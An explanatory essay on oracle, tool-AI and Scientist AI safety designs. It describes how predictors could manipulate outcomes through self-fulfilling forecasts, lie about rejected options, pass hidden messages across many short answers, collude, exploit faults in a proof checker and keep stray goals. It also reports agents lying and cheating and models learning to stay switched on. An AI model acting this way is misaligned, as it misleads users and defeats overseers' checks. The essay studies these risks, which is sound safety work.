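| Forecast | Expected score if erased | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.0068 |
| 90% | −0.30 | −0.0030 |
| 100% | −0.60 | −0.0060 |

For the counterfactual oracle, announcing that a run is certain is the worst of these three choices, though it was the best for the ordinary oracle. The announcement would still cause a run if people read it, but the oracle would have shut down with a reward of 0. A message persuading people to release the oracle would also bring it no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of what causes the reward. The state of the real world isn't among the causes, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. Bengio and colleagues borrow the idea for some of the questions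 they would ask their Scientist AI.

This safeguard erases about 100 of every 10,000 answers before people can read them, and the oracle learns only from those 100. People can't simply ask a second oracle the lost questions, because the first might predict that they will and then forecast a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant where erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system plans with. People can then read every answer, but the designers must be able to specify that model and make the system use it.

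Some questions don't suit the design. The answer to "will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased. The design also rules out follow-up conversations, as Armstrong acknowledges in *Contest*, a post that offered prizes for good questions to ask such an oracle.

A counterfactual answer may also be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have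 been exactly right.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw for an answer to assume that nobody reads it, because anyone who has read the answer knows the assumption is false. The objection is strong for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn now that the forecast has been read. It is much weaker for a regulator who wants to know whether a bank will fail if nobody steps in, because the regulator would use that forecast to prevent the failure.

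The design's greatest weakness is its assumption that the oracle will learn to care only about this reward and lose interest in the world when it shuts down. Suppose it also cares slightly about causing a bank run, even one that happens after it has shut down. By forecasting 90% instead of 20%, it gives up 0.0098 in expected reward. But when people read the forecast, which happens 99% of the time, the chance of a run rises from about 16% to 90%. The false forecast is worthwhile if the oracle values a run at more than about 0.013, on a scale where a perfect score is worth 1. More frequent erasures would make it harder for a small stray goal to outweigh the reward, but they would also make the oracle less useful. With erasures half the time, the oracle would have to value a run at more than about 1.3, but people would lose half their answers.

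Even if training produces no stray goal, it might not produce the right one. Ideally, the system would give no weight to the effects of its own predictions, a property *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses as consequence-blindness. An oracle trained on erased answers could learn this, or it could learn to make its forecasts match events. Both goals earn the same reward in training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did in CoinRun, and they lead to different behaviour only when people read the answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds it unclear whether realistic training would favour consequence-blindness, partly because it is hard even to list all the ways a prediction can influence events.

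### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can write. A low-bandwidth oracle picks one item from a list that people have drawn up in advance, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of 32 companies. If the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the reward could be:

R(o) = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

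The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 32 companies, picking the tenth best earns about 0.71.

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which can write anything if it has learned a stray goal, a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers, such as company names. It has no room for a persuasive speech, whatever its goal. But people have to be sure that every item on the list is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, though nobody knows how to make that estimate for a superintelligence. A short answer can also do great damage if people have tied a large decision to it, as when a "yes" would launch a missile.

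An oracle limited to short answers could still send a longer message by planning across many of them. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain enough information for about 125 characters of ordinary text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle's goal to cover only its next answer.

Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose people consider five bits (a choice among 32 answers) safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

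A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. If investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, the oracle does best by naming the company whose price will rise the most once named, so it decides the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent, but it may be hard to identify those questions in advance.

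Low-bandwidth oracles can handle some questions that counterfactual ones can't, because people act on the answer before they score it. For example, to choose between several research projects, people could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, although the oracle would then have a reason to prefer projects that merely look impressive. The approach doesn't suit requests for a new proof, an engineering design or an explanation, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance. An oracle that outputs only machine-checked proofs needs a different kind of filter.

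### Better scoring rules

Later researchers have tried to let people ask ordinary questions and read the answers, while using scoring to fix the AI's incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution for questions with two possible outcomes. If the forecast's effect on the outcome has a known limit, people can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they want.

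But the rule is impractical. The stakes have to vary enormously with the probability, as if a human forecaster could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this defect, and that no rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the oracle prefers some accurate forecasts to others. In the bank example, it would choose a forecast close to either 10% or 90%, depending on the rule, so making it honest wouldn't stop it from steering the outcome.

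They are more hopeful about training that never lets the oracle compare the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. The trainer publishes a forecast, sees how likely the event becomes, adjusts the forecast towards that figure and repeats. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% would drift down to 10%, and one of 70% would drift up to 90%. The final forecast is accurate, and the oracle hasn't chosen it to get a better score. But what happens to the bank then depends on an arbitrary first forecast.

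In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the model and builds a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast that gives only one number is then wrong, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. A conditional forecast can be right if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it.

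Conditional forecasts give an oracle a new way to steer people's choices, because it can lie about the option it wants them to reject. Hudson takes an example from earlier work on decision markets. Option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has 25%. The user picks the option with the better forecast, and the oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. If the oracle is honest, the user picks A and the oracle expects a score of −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user picks B and never discovers the lie, because nobody tries A. B's likely failure is easier to predict, so the oracle expects a better score of −0.56.

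Hudson proposes asking two oracles and giving each one its own score minus the other's. The user believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one oracle lies about A and the other is honest, the user picks A, and the liar can expect to lose by 0.22. If both lie, the user picks B and they tie at 0, so either could gain by telling the truth about A. Making the world more predictable no longer helps an oracle, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that the user gets the best option in every equilibrium (a situation where neither oracle can gain by changing its answers while the other's stay the same). Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can guarantee this without building in the user's preferences about outcomes.

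The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Oracles that make the same errors would not correct each other. This is a realistic concern because Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that AI models make correlated forecasting errors. Two oracles that shared a goal outside the competition could also agree to lie and accept the tie.

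Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward correct performative forecasts, and propose two fixes. One bases the score mainly on how well things turn out for the user, which requires the user to write down what counts as a good outcome. The other scores the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would then all get a perfect score, and 100% would lose points. But estimating a quadratic gap without bias requires at least two independent outcomes of the same forecast, and a particular bank run can't be repeated.

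Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice among them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate if the oracle reported it. Any rule for picking one could hide a preference about the founder's future. So the oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, determined by a formula fixed in advance. This is the smallest set that consists exactly of the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole answer or any part of it. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists.

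The answer is sometimes a simple range. Suppose the start-up would have a 40% chance with no forecast, and that a higher forecast never lowers its real chance. Suppose also that people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single figure within it. The oracle would then report "10% to 40%", where 40% is the chance with no forecast and 10% is the level that repeated forecasts would settle at. This range leaves out the self-fulfilling 90% forecast, which the founder would surely like to know about. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, here 10% to 90%, but it is much less informative. Designers would have to choose between the two versions. He also leaves open how to train a system to estimate people's reactions to answers it never gives.

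### Has anyone tried these designs on current models?

The tests so far have used very small systems. Besides the network with 26 companies, Hudson trained models in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that rewarded them for influencing the user's choice. Ordinary models learned to manipulate. They became more accurate about the options users picked but less accurate about the options overall, and the users' results stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scores did not learn to manipulate. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model removed manipulation the model had already learned, and worked faster than training without the incentive to manipulate.

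No one appears to have published a test of the counterfactual, low-bandwidth, zero-sum or set-valued designs on a current language model. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment on the people who use oracles. A chess player would receive advice from a far stronger program without knowing whether it was designed to make the player win or lose. This could show how well people cope with a deceptive adviser, at least in a game with clear rules and a definite result.

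Today's general-purpose models are quite different from both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, even when companies don't let them act. They write at length, hold long conversations and answer questions that nobody has vetted. Developers also train them partly on ratings from people who have read the answers, whereas the counterfactual design scores only answers that nobody has read. The easiest part of that design to adopt would be its rule that forecasts used for training stay sealed until the outcome is known.

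## Can an AI explain the world without pursuing goals in it?

Most of the oracle designs use a system that pursues a good score, with scoring rules that reward honest answers. Advocates of tool AI hope to build a system without goals that only displays results or options for people to act on.

### A map program that doesn't drive

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI while explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. One of his complaints was that the institute's researchers assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

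His counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and try again. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to take the route.

Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do most to raise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some good alternatives. The tool can also recommend collecting more data if that would help. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a far more capable AI could too, provided its programmers could separate the calculating from the acting.

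In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky treated tool AIs as a kind of planning oracle and argued that having them plan without carrying out the plan removes less danger than it seems to. To find a good plan, a tool has to search through possible actions, predict their results and rank them, just as an agent does. The plan then goes to people who asked for it because they wanted to act on it.

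Suppose a city asks for the best plan to cut road deaths, and an AI tool ranks millions of plans by predicted deaths alone. The winning plan might have thousands of other effects, and any summary short enough to read must omit most of them. The tool can choose well which effects to include only if it has a good model of what people care about. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, concluded that people who follow big, complicated plans without understanding them could help an AI take over the world without knowing it.

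Yudkowsky did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. He wrote in the same discussion that most possible designs for a very capable AI are dangerous, and that calling an AI a tool doesn't make a safe design much easier to find.

Karnofsky was right that a bad plan is different from a deliberate trick, and that nothing about a map program would lead it to trick anyone. But his argument depends on separating the calculating from the acting, and programmers can't do that with a large language model. They didn't write the step in which the model weighs its options, so they can't detach that step from the one in which it words its answer. Developers also train these models partly on readers' ratings, so even a model that only displays text has been trained to write summaries for their effect on readers.

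### Many services instead of one planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that AI could have broad ability without a single system that plans everything. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking proofs. Each service does a bounded job with the resources that job needs and delivers the result. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could become as capable as any single superintelligent agent, although no service would need a goal beyond its own job. For a large project, one service could propose plans, others could look for faults in them, and people would choose which plan to use.

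Drexler's earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), is about limiting what such systems know. Developers would use a powerful but untrusted system to find a very short description of how to learn well, because a short description has little room for hidden content. They would then build fresh systems from that description and give each one only the knowledge its field requires.

A service that cares only about its own small job has little use for power, for the same reason as a myopic AI. The argument is weaker if the services aren't really separate. Companies now offer one general-purpose model as a translator, a programmer and a research assistant. A thousand copies doing separate, bounded jobs might look like Drexler's services, but they would share whatever goals their training had produced. If one copy checked another's plan, it might have the same blind spots or the same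 reasons to approve a bad plan.

### Theories and probabilities

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that has no goals. In spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero's main project is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025.

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and each theory is made of statements about causes and effects. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It doesn't choose an action or decide what to tell anyone.

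The world model keeps many theories at once and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit:

weight of a theory is proportional to 2^(−length in bits) × chance of the data if the theory is true

The inference machine then approximates an average of all the theories' predictions, using these weights. Suppose a factory wants to release warm water into a river, and only two theories about the fish are in the running. The numbers are invented:

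| Theory | Length | Chance of the data | Weight | Chance that the release kills many fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish tolerate warm water | 100 bits | 0.02 | 2/3 | 1% |
| Warm water kills them in dry summers | 103 bits | 0.08 | 1/3 | 40% |

The second theory fits the data four times as well, but its three extra bits divide its weight by eight, so it has half the weight of the first. The averaged risk is 14%. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1%, and Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to discourage this kind of overconfidence in a neural network.

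Written text needs special treatment because much of it is false or self-interested. If a flat-earth website makes a claim about gravity, the system records as fact only that the website made the claim. It treats the truth of the claim as an unknown that the theories have to account for. A language model learns to continue such text, whereas the Scientist AI has to explain why somebody wrote it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* extends this to goals. The system would treat what people write about lying or clinging to power as evidence about people, and would have no incentive to imitate them.

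Bengio and colleagues also expect a good theory to be much shorter than the calculations needed to apply it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. They therefore plan to train the inference machine on artificial examples generated by the world model, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. So far, researchers have tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than leading AI models.

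### Judging another AI's plan

Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. Suppose an AI agent runs the factory and proposes the warm-water release, and its owners have told it not to do serious damage to the river. The guardrail would work as follows:

1. It lists plausible meanings of the rule, such as "don't poison the drinking water" and "don't kill many fish".
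2. It estimates the chance that the release would violate each of them. This might be 0.1% for the drinking water and 14% for the fish.
3. It blocks the release if the risk under any plausible meaning is above a limit set by people, say 1%.

The agent can't get a plan approved by finding a convenient reading of the rule, because the guardrail blocks any plan that violates the rule under another plausible reading. But the guardrail has to understand the plan at least as well as the agent does, a requirement Bengio and colleagues accept. A small checker that uses little compute therefore wouldn't be enough for a very capable agent.

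The Scientist AI can check its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing a harm its designers have listed, so it withholds the answer. The check compares the risk with what it would be if the system gave no answer:

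added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the added risk would be about 3.7. If it were 29%, the added risk would be about 0.05, so withholding the answer would achieve little.

### How a goal might still get in

Bengio and colleagues address the risk that agency could emerge in a system they designed to have none. A predictor with the goal of being accurate could steer events to make them easier to predict, as the bank oracle did. The researchers' main precaution is to train the system on a fixed set of data with a fixed objective. Training then changes only the numbers inside the network, and events that follow an answer can't raise the system's score.

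Impossible questions could also let a hidden goal influence the AI's answers. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is a contradiction, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden goal could determine which one the AI gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject questions whose premises are impossible or nearly so.

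They also give the system no memory from one question to the next, since an agent needs some lasting record of what it is trying to do. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they would leave out any mention of the AI or ask about an imaginary world where its answers have no effect.

A goal could also be hidden inside one of the theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would take extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. They add that a network that used some of its capacity for secret plans would have less left for accurate predictions. Both are real disadvantages, but a theory can make up for ten bits by fitting the data 1,024 times as well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder version of the problem in 2016: what if a theory contained agents who predicted everything correctly until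 an answer mattered to them? The past data would not count against such a theory. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely but say it needs more research.

Designing experiments is the part of the plan closest to agency. A separate generator would favour experiments likely to settle which theory is right, so it would have a preference about what people do next. Tampering with the data source might look like a very informative experiment. Bengio and colleagues would rule out such tampering, model the AI as standing outside the experiment, and have the guardrail check each proposal. These rules are sensible, but the generator needs them because it selects actions for their results.

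### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026 the group turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight, by more than a set amount.

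Their central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means developers must never reward, rank or select a predictor based on the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing the version of a model whose forecasts turn out best after release, because that could favour a version that had influenced the events it forecast. Developers may include those events in later training data, but only as ordinary observations.

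They also define consequence invariance mathematically. Suppose someone swaps possible futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, without changing the past. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after the swap, with the labels changed to match.

One of their examples is a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, but never goes below 25% or above 75%. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 5 would forecast a 75% chance of a move right when the marker is below 5 and a 25% chance when it is above 5, and every forecast would be accurate. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at position 3 must forecast 25% at position −3. It can't steer towards 5 from both sides, because that would require forecasting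 75% at both positions. It can still steer towards 0, because the forecasts that do so are their own mirror image. Consequence invariance therefore rules out many hidden preferences, but not all.

The theorem compares predictors that have about the same loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the correct probabilities given the data. It says:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

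R is the largest share of randomly initialised networks, at any given level of loss, that are dangerous predictors. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

The proof takes only a few lines. At each level of loss, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all levels can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result is simple algebra once one grants that training has a limited effect. Almost everything depends on the premises:

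| What has to be true | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | A geometric argument that harmful errors must fit together in an unusual way |
| Training doesn't strongly favour them | No part of training rewards consequences |
| A guardrail with the correct probabilities would keep the total risk low | An assumption to check for each use |
| The starting assumptions and the data are neutral | A requirement on the designers |
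| The system understands statements as people mean them | Informal arguments and proposed tests |

The guardrail premise is open to question because small risks can accumulate across answers that each pass the check. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to add at most 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, and the system releases 100 answers that each add 0.09. If the effects add up, the total increase is 9, which raises a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 0.8%.

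Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't require independence, and they present the number only to give a sense of scale.

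A hidden goal would violate the assumption that errors are independent. One learned tendency could produce all 10,000 errors, just as a single tendency to run right made the CoinRun agent ignore the coin in level after level. The relevant probability would then be that of training producing the tendency, which could be far greater than 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors must still be rare among predictors with the same loss, whatever caused it. They concede that the geometric argument could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

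Sampling random networks can't settle this, since almost none would predict as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would be inconclusive.

The safety case for Scientist AI reports no experiments. It states what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but doesn't supply that software. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee, though it also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The safety case gives reasons to hope there is no trade-off but can't establish it, because nobody has yet measured the accuracy or safety of a full Scientist AI.

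It also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and larger agents that use the predictor as a component. Those omissions are reasonable in a first attempt, but the last one matters because a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could repeatedly ask a predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a program carry out each answer.

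### Where current models get their goals

Bengio believes that today's training makes this kind of redesign necessary. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 11, 2026), published after several serious incidents with AI agents, he traces such behaviour to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing goals, so they reproduce patterns that carry those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes them search for whatever actions lead to success. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, teach models to complete tasks with software tools, and reward behaviour that human raters like.

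Bengio warns that training a model on human approval sets an especially vague goal, because people can approve of answers that flatter or mislead them. He says a system has a goal when it behaves as if it were pursuing what training rewarded, and he makes no claim about what it experiences. On this account, a model could learn from human writing to keep itself switched on, without anyone giving it that goal. Trial and error could strengthen this behavior whenever staying on helps to finish a task.

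The explanation fits well with what researchers know about how these models are trained. But Bengio presents it as a set of hypotheses, and incidents with finished products can't show how much each training stage contributed. His emphasis has also changed somewhat. The 2025 paper said that a model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, although people could use it to pursue a goal by describing that goal in the prompt. The 2026 post treats imitation as a source of implicit goals. The two views are compatible if such a model has no goal of its own but can readily adopt the goals of the people it imitates.

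The remedy depends on which training stage does more of the damage. If reinforcement learning is mostly responsible, developers could get much of the benefit by using an ordinary language model and leaving that stage out. If imitation is also a serious problem, they would have to start again with data that separate facts from claims. LawZero has chosen to start again for its long-term design, but in the short term it would adapt existing language models to serve as less reliable guardrails.

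### Can strong prediction stay free of goals?

Some researchers doubt that removing rewards for consequences is enough. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce a network that searches for ways to reach some objective, because searching is an efficient way to do well on many tasks. That objective may differ from the one its developers used to train it. Searching can help a predictor too. It can better forecast a chess champion's next move by working out which moves are good, and a company's strategy by planning as the company would.

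Bengio answers that modelling a planner is different from being one. A historian can explain how a general planned a campaign without wanting to win it. The distinction is sound, but we can't tell from it which kind of system training will produce. A network that works out the plans of the people it models already has most of the machinery an agent needs, and a small further change would be enough to direct that machinery towards an objective of its own. The best reason to think this won't happen is that LawZero's training wouldn't reward the change. But it also wouldn't penalise an accidental objective that didn't lower the training score.

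It might also be hard to notice. Christiano and two colleagues called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. A model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, perhaps because it has learned to report what a person would believe. LawZero's design includes an Explainer, which proposes the statements behind an answer so that the predictor can assign a probability to each one. People could then inspect the reasoning, and statements that contradicted one another would raise the loss. According to the safety case, this only partly solves the problem, since a network could contain knowledge that never appears in its stated reasons.

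Despite these doubts, a disinterested predictor may be possible, but it would have to be tested in situations where a false forecast could advance a hidden goal. Good forecasts on ordinary questions would be poor evidence that it had no such goal. A useful early experiment would train two models of similar ability on the same subjects, one with LawZero's method and one with ordinary methods, and compare how often each skews its risk estimates when a false estimate would bring about some result. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply, by retraining an existing language model with their objective and seeing whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

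### Task or training?

The Scientist AI and an ordinary chatbot could be given the same task, such as the question about the river, and both answer "14%". The chatbot might have learned to give figures that please factory owners, while the Scientist AI's training would give it no incentive to please anyone. Any difference in safety would come from the training and the guardrail that checks the answer. Changing the subject from rivers to prime numbers would not change the chatbot's habits.

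The task matters in one special case of LawZero's argument. If none of the system's possible answers would affect the chance of the chosen harm, no predictor counts as dangerous, however its developers trained it and whatever goals it has. Advice about rivers, medicines or elections can't meet that condition, because people ask for it so they can act on it. A formal proof that goes only to a proof checker comes much closer to meeting it.

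## Would an AI that only proves theorems be safe?

Yudkowsky arrived at the same arrangement in an unfinished dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob points out a way it could do harm, Alice adds another restriction.

Alice first seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link that sends its answers to Earth. Bob suspects that a much cleverer mind could do something with the radio waves its own circuits give off. Alice puts the machine inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers. She decides not to tell it about people either, and he points out that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and fixes its arrival time, so that a delay can't carry a message.

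The machine can now send only a few bits, but that is enough for an important lie. Alice plans to ask it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. A hostile machine could name the policy that favours other hostile machines, and nobody could tell that it had lied.

In Alice's last change, the questions become theorems that people choose in advance and state in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms for mathematics. The machine writes proofs, a verifier checks them and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that the whole system, called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, "might actually work".

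It might work because the machine, like the earlier prover that outputs a single bit, can no longer lie. It can only withhold a proof it has found, so it can't mislead people who treat a 0 as no information.

Bob then says that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis (which a general-purpose model has since helped to prove), and Bob asks how that would save the world. He thinks such a system would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own research only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up theorems. Alice offers to let the system suggest theorems too. Bob then worries that it could outline a design for a new AI, prove something true about it and hide a trap inside. He is judging the system by whether it could save the world, which is a very high standard, and a system that failed it could still be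 worth having.

### A sounder part for a larger machine

Sarma and Hay had a more modest and practical aim. They expected future AI systems to rely on computer algebra for calculations, and they wanted to remove flaws in it that a larger AI could exploit.

Such flaws are easy to find. A program asked to solve (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1) = 0 may simplify the left side to x − 1 and report that x = 1, although the original expression is 0/0 at that point, which is undefined. Programs also give a general formula for the integral of xⁿ that fails when n is −1, where the right answer is a logarithm. Each part of the program works correctly on its own, but the parts don't share a precise account of what an expression means.

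A theorem prover does have such an account, but it tends to be poor at algebra. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which needed both kinds of program. The theorem prover Isabelle set up an induction, showing that the claim holds for 5 and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. The algebra system Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵.

The combined proof is only as reliable as Maple, unless Isabelle checks what Maple did. At one extreme, engineers can build the theorem prover on top of the algebra system and trust every calculation. At the other, they can rebuild the algebra inside the theorem prover, which then proves each simplification correct. This is much safer, but existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years to build. Sarma and Hay suggest easier steps in the meantime, such as flagging every line of a proof that relies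 on unchecked algebra and giving it a rough confidence rating.

This is useful engineering whatever one thinks of superintelligence. It makes the mathematics trustworthy but not the larger AI, and Sarma and Hay don't claim otherwise. An AI could still use flawless algebra to work out a harmful plan.

### What would the prover want?

None of Alice's restrictions changes the machine's goal. If that goal is to make the verifier output 1 and the theorem is hard, extra computers are as useful to a machine on the Moon as to one anywhere else. A sealed chamber may leave it too little chance of seizing any to make an attempt worthwhile, but they would still help it reach its goal.

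Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reaches a similar view of STEM AI, a broader proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger thinks the best possible system of this kind would probably have instrumental goals that put it in conflict with people. The proposal therefore relies on keeping the model from ever considering anything outside its problems.

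A prover could also exploit a fault in its proof checker, which would need no extra computers. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a single fault that lets the checker accept a contradiction would let the prover "prove" anything. Suppose a search for a valid proof has a 1% chance of success and a search for such a fault has a 5% chance. A prover whose only goal is to have its proofs accepted will look for the fault, which it can then reuse for every later theorem.

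A prover whose goal was to find real proofs would have no reason to exploit such a fault. But the two goals earn the same reward in training until the prover is good enough to find faults, and then training starts to favour the wrong one.

### Could a prover be unaware of people?

The strongest argument that a mathematics-only AI would be safe is that it might not know there is a world to take over. Nothing in the axioms of arithmetic implies that planets, computers or people exist. A system could learn without any human writing by setting itself problems and trying to solve them, much as some game-playing programs learned by playing against themselves. It might then become extremely good at mathematics without knowing that it runs on a computer or that the computer can be switched off.

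This seems plausible for a prover somewhat better than the best human mathematicians. It's harder to be sure about a far better one, since nobody knows how much it could infer from its own workings.

Keeping the system ignorant would also take a lot of discipline. The files in Lean's mathematical library contain their authors' names and comments in English, so developers would have to strip these out. If they wanted the system to write programs as well, they would have to clean the variable names too, because a name like "customer_address" reveals that there are customers and that they have addresses. Developers of an expensive system will also want to measure and debug it, which means connecting it to ordinary computers. If the system came across a flaw in the software around it, it might not need to know much about people to exploit that flaw.

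*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that even very abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them, particularly if people have translated practical problems into puzzle form. For example, a thousand theorems about traffic flow would give the AI a strong hint that the world outside contains things that travel.

Kumar and Garrabrant still want more research on AI that doesn't model people, partly because people could audit its work more reliably. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transport system and people who review the design before building it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI produces 90 good designs and 10 bad ones, and the reviewers approve all the good ones. If the AI models only transport, perhaps they also approve one bad design by chance, so about 1% of the approved designs are bad. If it also models what reviewers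 tend to overlook, perhaps they approve nine bad designs, so about 9% of the approved designs are bad. Both AIs produce the same number of good designs, but approval is much weaker evidence that a design from the second AI is good.

For formal proofs the reviewer is a program, so an AI that knows nothing about people has no such advantage. But millions of rounds of training against Lean would teach the AI which proofs Lean accepts, including any it accepts by mistake, and cleaning the training data would not prevent that.

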